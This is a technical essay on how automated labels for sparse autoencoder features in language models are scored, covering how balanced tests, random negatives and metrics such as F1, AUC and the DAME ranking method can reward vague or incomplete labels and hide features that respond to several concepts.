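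The question is also worded as if the feature corresponds to a word with a meaning. One feature activates on words that start with "Char", and the model explained it with what seem to be definitions of "charity" and "charming". Kharlapenko and colleagues had more success with features like this when they asked the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it.

Their main check for failed explanations compares the feature's direction with the model's activity at the end of the prompt. If the two remain dissimilar at every scale, the explanation is probably poor. An explainer could use this check to decide when to decline, but the check is sometimes wrong. A feature that they call "Sara"/"trace" passed although its explanations were wrong, and another failed although its explanations captured some of its meaning. The best cut-off also seems to differ between layers.

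Explanations from a feature's direction are wrong in different cases from labels based on examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined 100 features for which a judge model had decided that the explanation from the feature's direction disagreed with Neuronpedia's label, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few top examples. By their stricter standard, only the explanation from the direction was right for 20 features, and only Neuronpedia's label was right for 21. Both were wrong for 15, and both were right for most of the rest. They suggest reading both. A disagreement may also be a quick sign that one label is not enough, although sometimes one description names a word and the other gives its meaning.

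### A test with known answers

Nobody can be certain of the correct label for a real feature. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using artificial functions with known rules. Of these, 200 respond to concepts, 140 of them to a single concept and 60 to either of two, such as winter sports or plants. Each function takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the word is related to the function's concept or concepts. The explainer has to work out the rule. In the prompt, it is told that there may be more than one concept and asked to name them all, but it is also asked for "a good simple description" that covers most of the function's behaviour.

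GPT-4 scored 0.56 on average when it chose its own test words. Language models tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function for spiders. GPT-4 scored 0.89 when it was given the function's output for ten words, two of them related to the function, and running more tests afterward did not change that score. Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's outputs. In one case, it then described a function for journalism as responding to physical objects.

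These scores are averages over all 200 functions. Schwettmann and colleagues chart the results for the two-concept functions but don't give the numbers. They say that complex functions are usually harder to describe than simple ones.

The scoring method is lenient toward half-right descriptions. A judge model reads the description and three words, and picks the word to which the function should respond. It does this ten times for each function. Suppose the function responds to winter sports or plants, the description mentions only winter sports, and half of the correct words come from each concept. The judge can identify the winter sports but has to guess when the correct word is a plant, so the expected score is

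½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

Naming only one of a function's two concepts scores ⅔, twice the score for guessing, even though the description leaves out half of what the function does. If GPT-4 had described all 140 single-concept functions perfectly and named only one concept for each of the other 60, its average would have been (140 + 60 × ⅔)/200 = 0.90. Its actual score was 0.89, so it could have never found a second concept, or it could have found both concepts every time and made more mistakes on the single-concept functions.

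Results for functions with exceptions are clearer. One such function returns the capital of any country except those in South America. GPT-4 was instructed to report exceptions, but it almost always missed them and described only the general rule. It still scored slightly higher on these functions than on the same functions without exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to lenient scoring, since only two of the ten tests involved an exception. They think GPT-4 probably missed the exceptions because it tried too few inputs. If so, changing the format of its answer would not have helped, because it had not found the evidence.

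GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current explainers would do. But the test would give a half-right description just as much credit if it came from a newer model.

### The case for a forced guess

Even an incomplete label such as "text about cats" gives researchers a hypothesis to test, which "uninterpretable" does not. Li and colleagues defend their trained explainers partly on these grounds, arguing that such descriptions offer quick access to a model's internals but that researchers must check them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

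Rough labels can also be good enough when a study combines many of them. In the study by Zhuo and colleagues, GPT-5.5 classified 87% of the labels for one expert as being about Java, compared with 2% of the labels for other experts. A moderate number of wrong labels would not change the conclusion that this expert specialises in Java.

However, a hypothesis is only useful in this way if someone tests it, and the test must include activating passages that do not fit the label. A researcher who checks "text about cats" only on passages about cats won't discover that the feature also responds to tax law. The defence is weaker still when researchers use the labels as data. Li and colleagues treat the Neuronpedia descriptions as correct answers in both training and evaluation, although they acknowledge that the descriptions contain errors.

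### What calibrated abstention would require

An explainer is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives 80% confidence should pass a test on new passages. Ratings such as "high" and "medium" don't correspond to known pass rates until someone measures what share of the labels in each group pass.

The explainer also needs an incentive to decline. Suppose a correct label is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth nothing. If the label is correct with probability p, writing it is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)c, which is the same as

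p > c/(b + c).

If the penalty for a wrong label is three times the reward for a correct one, the explainer should decline whenever its label has less than a 0.75 probability of being correct. If there is no penalty for wrong labels, it should never decline. A pipeline that scores a missing label as zero is close to the second case, because a useless label also gets a simulation score of about zero.

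Researchers have to test calibration on cases where they know the right answer. Sets of random sentences, like those in the BERT study, could serve as one control. If a researcher presents them as activating examples, the explainer should usually decline to label them. It need not decline every time, since both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets. However, explainers have written labels even for deliberately unrelated sentences.

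Functions that respond to either of two concepts, like those in *FIND*, could serve as another control. The right answer for these functions names both concepts, so the explainer needs to be able to report several separate meanings, as well as none. Researchers would also have to publish how often the explainer labels random sets and how often it declines to label clean features. The second figure is necessary because an explainer that always declined would never write a wrong label.

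## Why can a vague label score well?

An explainer that has to cover cats and tax law in one phrase can always choose a vaguer phrase, such as "text about home life, pets and money". This label fits so much text that it misses hardly any active passages. It also wrongly fits many inactive passages, but the usual tests give those far less weight than they have in real text.

### The same label on a test and in the corpus

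Suppose the vague label fits all 1,000 active passages in the corpus and 20% of the 999,000 inactive ones. A detection test takes 100 active and 100 inactive passages at random. The label matches all of the active ones (r = 1) and on average 20 of the inactive ones (f = 0.2), so

F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f) = 2/2.2 ≈ 0.91.

The label's balanced accuracy is 0.90. Most researchers would accept either score. But in the corpus the label fits 200,800 passages (1,000 + 199,800), and the feature is active on only 1,000 of them. The label's precision is therefore about 0.5%, or about 200 wrong predictions for every correct one.

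The two results differ because the test changes the proportions of active and inactive text. If a share π of passages activates the feature, the label's precision is

p = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A balanced test sets π to 1/2, which gives a precision of 83%. In the corpus π is 0.001, so each percentage point of f adds 9,990 wrong matches, against at most 1,000 right ones. For labels that fit every active passage, the figures are:

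| Inactive passages that fit the label | F1 on a balanced test | Precision in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.976 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.1% |

The last row describes a label such as "text", which fits everything and still gets an F1 of 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing, so balanced accuracy is the safer score for spotting such labels.

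Balanced tests can be defended on the grounds that scorers make mistakes. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated passages whatever the label, no label for this feature could show a precision above 9% in the corpus. Low precision there may then come from the scorer's errors, while a balanced test at least lets a researcher compare labels. But the comparison is coarse, since labels with 50% and 2% precision differ by only about 0.02 in F1. With 100 inactive passages, chance alone can also hide the difference. A label that fits 1% of inactive text will match none of the 100 in 37% of tests, and it then gets a perfect score despite a precision of 9%.

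### Why random negatives reveal so little

Most inactive passages that a tester picks at random have nothing to do with the feature. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", suppose that one inactive passage in 200 contains "stop" in some other setting. A random sample of 100 inactive passages then has a 61% chance of containing no such passage. In that case, the label "the word 'stop'" would make no mistakes, although it leaves out the condition that "don't" or "won't" comes first. The test would need sentences like "the bus stop is closed" to show that the label is too broad, and random sampling seldom picks them.

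In 2024, EleutherAI described random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision and expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grew and their features became rarer and more specific. Random counterexamples are still in use. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the protocol of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. In that protocol, the scorer sorts activating examples from random non-activating ones, and the score is its accuracy.

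Some tests are also very small. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the scorer reads eight passages of 128 tokens, four active and four inactive, and selects those that fit the label. If the four inactive passages were a random sample, a label that fits 20% of inactive text would match none of them 41% of the time. The study averages scores across 1,000 features, which reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a bias toward broad labels. Its explainer prompt also asks for "one concise, general pattern" and forbids searching for a trigger token. That is reasonable for features that respond to whole passages, but it encourages broad labels, which are the hardest to catch with so few inactive passages.

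### Which scores can detect a broad label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves. They treated each evaluation as a comparison of two lists. One list holds the feature's activation on every input, and the other holds how well each input fits the label, according to people, an annotated dataset or a language model. A score is a formula applied to the two lists, so they could compare 18 formulas, including those used in 19 earlier evaluation methods.

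Vision researchers have often shown people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits. This procedure measures only coverage, because it leaves out images on which the neuron is inactive. It is popular partly because people have to judge only a handful of images, whereas precision also depends on all the other images that might fit the label.

Their opening example is a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label, "pet", has a coverage of 1. So does "animal", which fits all six pictures, so coverage alone does not distinguish them. Precision does, at 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", but it is also 1 for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Intersection over union, the score that Mu and Andreas used, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33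 for "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks that any score should pass. Both start from the list of inputs that fit the correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required a fall for over 90% of units. They applied the checks to real units in eight settings, from image and language models, and to idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. The results for real units include:

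| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (coverage) | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
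| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

AUC is the probability that an active input fits the label better than an inactive one, with ties counting half. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed.

The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different samples. Correlation, which is the simulation score, detects broad labels almost every time if the sample represents all inputs. For the top-and-random version, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 at random, and the score then missed about 40% of the broad labels. In an example from EleutherAI, a scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" can predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because most occurrences of "stop" in such a sample come from the active passages. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the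 relatively low F1 scores found in an audit of top-scoring GPT-2 labels to the same bias.

Most of the failures involve rare features. If a feature is active on a share γ of inputs, doubling its correct label adds wrong matches on a share γ/(1 − γ) of the inactive inputs. Coverage stays at 1, so balanced accuracy falls by only

γ / (2(1 − γ)).

For a feature that is active on 10% of inputs, this is a fall of 0.056, which is easy to see. For the feature about cats and tax law, with γ = 0.001, the fall is 0.0005, too small to count as a fall in the test. On the full data, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 however rare the feature is, because half of the label's matches are now wrong.

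F1 therefore passed on data that kept the true proportions. Labelling pipelines usually compute it on a balanced sample, where it loses this advantage because the sampling removes most of the wrong matches. On 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the doubled label for cats and tax law would have an expected f of 0.001 and an F1 of about 2/2.001 = 0.9995. F1 would fall by 0.0005, the same as balanced accuracy, and would fail the extra-labels test.

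Real labels that are too broad don't add things at random. "Animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", not arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They also measured how reliably each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, using units whose meaning they knew, mostly neurons in the last layer of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation reached 0.88 on representative data but only 0.66 on top-and-random samples, slightly below recall at 0.67. F1 reached 0.81. Output neurons may behave differently from features deeper in a network, so the ranking of the scores that passed the test is less certain than the failures of the others, which also follow from the arithmetic.

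One suggestion is to correct for the sampling instead of abandoning it. In the balanced test for cats and tax law, each active passage stands for 10 passages in the corpus and each inactive one for 9,990. The 20 wrong matches therefore count as 199,800, which returns the precision to 0.5%. For good labels, however, the corrected figure is very noisy. If a label fits only 0.1% of inactive text, its true precision is 50%, but about nine tests in ten will contain no wrong match and give an estimate of 100%. A single wrong match lowers the estimate to 9%. A small test is enough to identify a very vague label, but measuring the precision of a good one takes thousands of inactive passages.

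### Perfect scores and silent words

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from a real network. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of part of a network from its input. The explainer, Llama 3.1, read 40 activating passages from across a feature's activation range, and the same model then judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. The paper reports F1 because features are inactive far more often than they are active, which can make accuracy misleading. But F1 was calculated on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so it could not reflect that imbalance either.

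Quirke and colleagues picked one feature from those with perfect scores on both detection and fuzzing, without looking for a striking case. Its label describes the verb "search" and its variants, in contexts of looking for something, someone or information. The words that activate the feature fit this label and include "searching", "looking" and "quest". But when Quirke and colleagues read the activating passages closely, they found several uses of the same words, both before and after the active ones, that did not activate the feature. For example, one passage that lists book titles contains a "Search" on which the feature is inactive.

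The label is therefore too broad, although nobody knows what distinguishes the uses of "search" that activate the feature from those that don't. The difference may come from something other than meaning. In these transcoders, only a fixed number of features can be active on a token, so the "search" feature may sometimes respond too weakly to be one of them. Another feature may also have absorbed some uses of the word, as the feature for "short" absorbed that word from the feature for words that start with S. In either case, "the word 'search'" would be a fair description of what the feature represents but a poor predictor of when it is active.

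Quirke and colleagues partly blame the random negatives and suggest that inactive passages with a similar meaning might have revealed the problem. Such passages would help only if some contained "search" without activating the feature anywhere. The exceptions the researchers found are in passages that activate the feature elsewhere. Detection tests only whether a passage activates the feature somewhere, so the correct answer for these passages is still yes. A fuzzing test could reveal the exceptions if it deliberately marked the inactive uses of "search".

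Their other case shows how a feature can get a vague label. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature is active inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. At lower strengths, it is active on all sorts of text that is not code. Its label describes special characters and symbols that mark comments, separate parameters or stand for mathematical operations, and doesn't mention Python or docstrings. An explainer given examples from the whole range has to reconcile the docstrings with unrelated text, and a broad description of symbols may be the easiest way. Using examples from the whole range prevents labels that describe only the strongest activity, but it can also produce vague labels like this one.

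Quirke and colleagues removed weak activations by training transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. In a single run on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, a small language model, the average fuzzing F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.88 and the average detection F1 from 0.67 to 0.84. But in the 135-million-parameter version, the change also produced very frequently active features with no clear meaning, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens. A plain average gives such a feature no more weight than one that is active once in 10,000 tokens. When they weighted features by how often they were active, the advantage disappeared in the smaller model. They suspect that the mixture of concepts had moved from weak activations into very frequent features.

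Another test is to have a language model write new text that fits the label and check whether the text activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from this label did not activate the feature at all, but texts written from a narrower label, which names the Dart programming language and terms such as "package:flutter", activated it very strongly. Neuronpedia labels another feature as third-person singular verbs, and texts written from that label also failed to activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own explainer, so they are weak evidence of how common such labels are.

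Having a writer produce new text from a label, then checking whether the text activates the neuron, tests the label's precision. This requires no search for negatives, because a broad label gives the writer many ways to miss the trigger. A label can also fail because the writer is weak, as EleutherAI pointed out when a significant fraction of its own labels produced no activating text. Used alone, the test favours narrow labels. For example, the label "dog" would score well for a "pet" neuron, because every text about a dog would activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring precision on generated text and coverage on existing text, then combining the two into an F1 score.

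### Choosing harder negatives

The more common remedy is to replace random negatives with hard ones, which are inactive passages that resemble the active ones or fit the label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use hard negatives because existing labels tend to be too broad and fail to account for polysemanticity. They choose inactive sentences similar to the activating ones, since these are more likely to prove a label wrong. Their explainer also writes a structured explanation made up of components, rather than a single phrase, and refines it step by step through a tree-based search. Both the format and the search improved the explanations, and the closer negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

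Each change makes the other more useful. Harder negatives lower the score of "text about home life, pets and money", but an explainer that may write only one phrase has no good replacement. If it may list several components, it can write "cats" and "tax law" instead of a phrase broad enough to cover both. A tester can then look for negatives close to each component.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds similar passages automatically by joining all of a feature's activating examples into one string. An embedding model turns the string into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method picks the inactive passages whose numbers are closest. A single string works poorly for a mixed feature because if 70% of the examples are about cats, the nearest inactive passages may also be mostly about cats, which would leave the tax-law side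 untested. Grouping the examples by subject before the search would avoid this.

Another approach uses the SAE's other features. If two features have similar directions, a passage that activates only one of them makes a good negative for the other. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same labels on random negatives and on harder ones chosen this way. For each of eight language models, they took 100 random SAE features, had one language model write the labels and another score them, and then swapped the two. They report the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. With Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the scorer, the average for standard SAEs ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 on random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 on harder ones. The average was lower on harder negatives for all eight models, both before and after the swap.

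For Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.68, which removes nearly half of the labels' advantage over guessing. So a good part of a label's apparent success on a standard test comes from distinguishing the feature's general subject from everything else. The labels don't account for all of the fall, because passages that activate a neighbouring feature are harder for any scorer to judge, and even a correct label would probably lose some accuracy on them. Running the scorer with labels known to be correct, for artificial features like those in *FIND*, would show how much accuracy is lost this way.

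Hard negatives can also come from the label. Suppose a tester fills half of the 100 inactive places with inactive passages that fit the vague label for cats and tax law, and draws the other half at random. The label matches all 50 of the chosen passages and about 10 of the random ones, so f = 0.6 and

F1 = 2/2.6 ≈ 0.77.

Its F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.77 and its balanced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70.

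However, a much better label would score almost the same on a test built this way. If a label fits every active passage and 0.1% of the inactive ones, its precision is 50%, a hundred times that of the vague label. But 999 inactive passages still fit it, more than enough to fill the 50 places, so f is just over 0.5 and F1 is 0.80. This kind of test can show that a label is too broad, but not by how much. Negatives that resemble the active passages avoid this problem, because the same set can test every label. Passages about hamsters and household budgets would fit the vague label and count against it, but they would not count against "cats or tax law".

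### Costs and blind spots

The most direct way to measure how overly broad a label is is to collect passages that fit it and count how many activate the feature. This takes more reading when fewer passages fit the label. The vague label fits about one passage in five, so a scorer has to read about 500 random passages to find 100 that fit. The label with 50% precision fits only one passage in 500, so the scorer would have to read about 50,000, which is 250 times as many as in a test with 200 passages. A pipeline could do this for a few important features, but hardly for millions.

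A judge model that reads only the labels could filter them with less compute. It could reject a label like "text", but it could not determine that "the word 'search'" is too broad. A language model could also write the near misses. EleutherAI considered this in 2024 but found that models were not good at writing text that almost contains a concept. Newer models may be better at it, and anyone can check the result by running the text through the network.

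Similarity search takes little enough compute to use widely, but embedding models mostly capture the subject of a passage. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a small embedding model to score features directly and found that the model was not very sensitive to which tokens the features were active on. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with scores based on human judgements, against 0.84 for a language model that did a related task. Negatives found by similarity for the "search" feature might be about rescue teams and sunken treasure without containing the word. They would test whether the label has the right subject, which was not in doubt. For features that depend on a single word, searching inactive passages for that word would make a harder test.

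Hard negatives also include only passages that the tester considers similar. A tester who looks for passages similar to "sun", "salt" and "silver" may never find "short", the exception that absorption created. Hard negatives are all inactive passages, so they can lower the score of a label that covers too much but not of one that leaves out a trigger.

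## What does a high score say about the number of concepts in a feature?

A label that leaves out a trigger loses coverage, but how much it loses depends on how common that trigger is in the test. Suppose that a label names one trigger, that this trigger accounts for a share p of the active passages, and that the label fits none of the inactive ones. Then r = p and f = 0, so

F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f) = 2p/(1 + p).

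For the feature about cats and tax law, the label "text about cats" has p = 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82. If 90% of the active passages were about cats, its F1 would be 0.95. A rare second meaning barely lowers the F1. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature that responds to sudden, brief events and, much less often, to the software Adobe Flash. If Adobe Flash accounted for 2% of the active passages, a label about sudden events would have an F1 of 0.99. Adobe Flash was still a clear concept. When a change in training gave it a separate feature, that feature had the highest fuzzing score in the paper's analysis of Gemma.

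Other scores are also lenient. The label "text about cats" has a balanced accuracy of (1 + p)/2 = 0.85. If the feature is rare and either on or off, the correlation over the whole corpus is about √p = 0.84. Correlation on representative data passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, though. Intersection over union is the strictest score because it equals p, which is 0.70 here.

### What else could explain the same score?

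The share p describes the examples in the test, which may not represent the corpus. If a tester uses only the strongest examples and all of them are about cats, then p = 1 and the label gets a perfect score, even if weaker examples are about other things. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) nevertheless defines monosemanticity as a high score. Its pipeline collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, then has Llama-3 judge whether another activating passage is consistent with them. As described, every passage in this test activates the feature, so a judge that always answered "consistent" would also produce a perfect score.

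Sampling across the range of activation reduces this risk. The *DECODE* pipeline takes five examples from each of four activation ranges, so a second meaning that activates the feature only weakly may appear. A rare second meaning could still be missing from all 20 examples.

A score below 1 is no easier to interpret, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same figure as a missing concept:

| Feature and label | r | f | F1 |
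|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and tax law, labelled "cats" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Cats only, labelled "cats", but the scorer misses 30% of the active passages | 0.70 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Cats only, with a vaguer label and some missed passages | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Five unrelated concepts, all in the label, but the scorer misses 30% of the active passages | 0.70 | 0 | 0.82 |

A high F1 limits how much the label can miss. Solving the formula for r gives r = F1(1 + f)/(2 − F1), which is at least F1/(2 − F1). An F1 of 0.95 therefore means that the scorer matched at least 90% of the test's active passages to the label. The rest, at most 10%, could come from one other concept, from 20 of them, or from the scorer's mistakes. Reading the missed passages would help tell these apart. If the label is "cats", a missed passage about cats suggests a scorer mistake, while one about tax law suggests that the feature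 also responds to something the label leaves out.

### A label that lists five concepts

Conversely, Zhang and Wang point out that if a feature responds to five unrelated concepts, a label listing all five can score as well as a correct label for a feature with one concept. They conclude that these scores measure whether people can put a feature's concepts into words, not how many concepts there are. Such scores alone don't support claims of monosemanticity. They also expect the problem to be worse for features that are often active, because the explainer has more examples to build a list from.

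This is an objection to using the score as a count of concepts. A perfect score is still the correct grade for the label, because the list does predict when the feature is active. Penalising every list would encourage explainers to write "text about cats" even when they know the feature also responds to tax law.

Zhang and Wang describe all these tests with one formula. Let e be the label, z a test item, and y(z) what the feature does on that item. The scorer predicts p_e(z) from the label, and p₀(z) is a guess made without it. With s as the rule that grades predictions, the label's contribution is

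P(e) = E[s(p_e(z), y(z))] − E[s(p₀(z), y(z))],

where E is the average over test items. A positive value means that the label improves the predictions. Nothing in the formula depends on how many concepts e contains.

Some tests cannot even show that a label is better than guessing. Suppose the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles is active on 0.01% of tokens and a tester draws 1,000 tokens at random. There is a 90% chance that the feature is inactive on all of them. A scorer can then get every answer right by always answering "inactive", whether the label is "Socrates", which leaves out Los Angeles, or "volcanoes", which has nothing to do with the feature. If a feature is active almost everywhere, the sample may contain no inactive tokens, so the test cannot reveal that a label also matches tokens where the feature is inactive.

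This weakness comes from purely random sampling, although Zhang and Wang attribute it to yes-or-no tests. The detection test by Paulo and colleagues always includes 100 activating passages. If half of those mentioned Los Angeles and not Socrates, the label "Socrates" would have an F1 of 0.67.

### How DAME works

Zhang and Wang propose a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), in which a judge model ranks passages by how strongly they activate the feature. They first measure each feature's dominance, which is its share of all SAE activity on a token:

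ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on token x. They average this share over many tokens, rank the features by it, and sample 20 features from each quarter of the ranking. This lets them report a separate score for the most dominant features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on each input, out of thousands of features.

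For each sampled feature, Zhang and Wang sort the 16-token passages that activate it from strongest to weakest. They give the 20 strongest to the explainer, Mistral-7B, along with the most active token in each passage but no activation values. The explanation must be one sentence of at most 15 words. From the other passages, they form three groups of 20: the strongest (A), the next strongest (B) and the weakest (C). Group C may include passages on which the feature is inactive.

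The judge, also Mistral-7B in the main study, then answers 20 questions. Each question contains the label and one passage from each group, with the most active token highlighted. The judge ranks the three passages by activation, and the feature's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is right. Three passages have six possible orders, so random guessing scores 1/6, or about 17%. But in the prompt Zhang and Wang describe, the right order is always A, B, C, so a judge that tended to rank passages in the order it read them would beat 1/6 without using the label.

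The method also leaves out rare features, because a feature needs at least 80 active passages to qualify. A typical scan covers 1,600 passages, so a feature has to be active in at least 5% of them. The feature for cats and tax law is active in 0.1% of passages, which would be one or two in a typical scan.

Ranking can detect errors about the relative strength of triggers that yes-or-no answers often miss. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a strong trigger and a medium one. They gave each feature a correct label and a second label that swapped the two strengths. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation on a scale of levels did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. But both labels name the same triggers, so this experiment does not test whether DAME can detect a mixture.

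### Would DAME penalise a list?

Suppose cats and tax law activate their feature equally strongly on average, and the passages in group C are unrelated to either. Suppose also that the judge applies each label perfectly and guesses when it cannot separate two passages. With the label "cats or tax law", the judge always puts C last but guesses between A and B, so the label scores 1/2. A correct label for a feature that responds only to cats also scores 1/2, for the same reason. DAME therefore gives the two features the same score, although one responds to twice as many concepts.

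The incomplete label "cats" does worse on the mixed feature. It scores 1/2 if A is about cats, whatever B is about. It scores 0 if only B is about cats, because the judge then puts B first, and 1/6 if both are about tax law. With 70% of passages about cats, the expected score is

0.70 × ½ + 0.21 × 0 + 0.09 × ⅙ ≈ 0.37.

Under these assumptions, an explainer gets a higher DAME score by listing both concepts. This encourages accurate labels, but it means that a high score does not show that a feature responds to only one concept.

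Zhang and Wang rely on the 15-word limit to discourage lists. But a list can be short ("cats or tax law" is four words), and the explainer often exceeded the limit, with labels averaging about 23 words. Several of the high-scoring labels they quote are lists. One that scored 0.9 includes conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs, which might be one concept (words that connect parts of a sentence) or three. When they raised the limit to 60 words for 28 SAEs, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2%. They acknowledge that DAME does not itself test whether each feature has only one concept.

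The example also shows why a low DAME score is ambiguous. A feature with one concept scores only 1/2 if its label doesn't help predict which passages activate it more strongly.

### Are the most dominant features more mixed?

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs. On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is fairly consistent but small, since 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question out of 20.

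The gap also varies between models. It was 6.3 points for a set of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, but in SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, the dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. For public SAEs of three larger Qwen3 models, the dominant quarter scored lower in only 42% to 50% of cases, no more often than expected if there were no difference. For Gemma-2-9B, it scored lower in 75%.

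Differences in how often features are active and limits on label length seem unlikely to explain the gap. Dominant features tend to be active more often, but the gap remained at about 2 points when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active about equally often. It also remained when they allowed longer labels. The choice of language models affects the gap more. Across different combinations of Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge, the average gap on six SAEs ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points.

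A yes-or-no test may miss the gap altogether. Zhang and Wang picked two SAEs in which the dominant features scored 9.5 and 11.8 points lower on DAME. On the same features, a yes-or-no test put the dominant quarter slightly ahead, by less than half a point. They take this as a sign that DAME exposes a weakness the other test misses. It could also mean that the strength of dominant features is harder to predict from a label, even if they respond to no more concepts than other features.

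Artificial data can help to separate these explanations, because the concepts are known and no judge is necessary. Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs on such data. For each feature, they used 25,000 examples to find the concept that was most consistently present when the feature was active, then measured the match on another 25,000. If the concept is present in a share a of the examples that activate the feature, and in a share b of all examples, the score is

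(a − b)/(1 − b).

This purity score is 1 if the feature is never active without the concept and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A feature that covers only part of a concept can still score 1.

The dominant quarter again scored lower, for instance 0.084 compared with 0.108 in SAEs with 512 features. A difference this consistent across the 210 SAEs would be very unlikely by chance, which supports the view that dominant features are more mixed, at least in artificial data. But both figures are close to 0, so the average feature in either group was often active without its best-matching concept. The scores may be low partly because the test counts every activation above zero, however weak.

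Zhang and Wang also compared the features of 105 of these SAEs with pairs of concepts. The activations of the dominant quarter of features had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.62 with the best pair joined by OR. For the other features, the figures were 0.27 and 0.36. The better fit of the pairs suggests that many features respond to either of two things. The dominant features would look cleaner than the others if correlation with a single concept were the only measure.

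### Features that cover part of a concept

A feature can also represent only part of a concept. In what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, several features add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but each is active in a different context. For example, an SAE might have no general feature for colour, only features that each respond to colour in a particular grammatical role.

In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens of a test corpus, with only seven in common, yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Each direction made the model favour "aim" more as the next word in most of the prompts. The labels "definite articles" and "possessives" could accurately describe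 when each feature is active, and score well, without revealing that the two features have much the same effect on the model.

In absorption, unlike sharding, a general feature exists. Sharding is hard to measure. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, but so were 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions. Zhang and Wang therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the contexts of selected pairs without telling it which were suspected cases of sharding and which were matched comparisons. It consistently identified two parts of one category, such as "they" and "he or she", in 13.3% of the suspected pairs and 3.3% of the comparison pairs. For more than half of the pairs in each group, it had too little evidence to judge.

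### Measures that need no label

Some measures assess the feature itself for signs of mixing, without using a label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead compares several descriptions of the same feature. Each label-free measure gives a score that should be higher when a feature has only one concept, but it doesn't count the concepts, and it depends on an assumption about what a single concept looks like.

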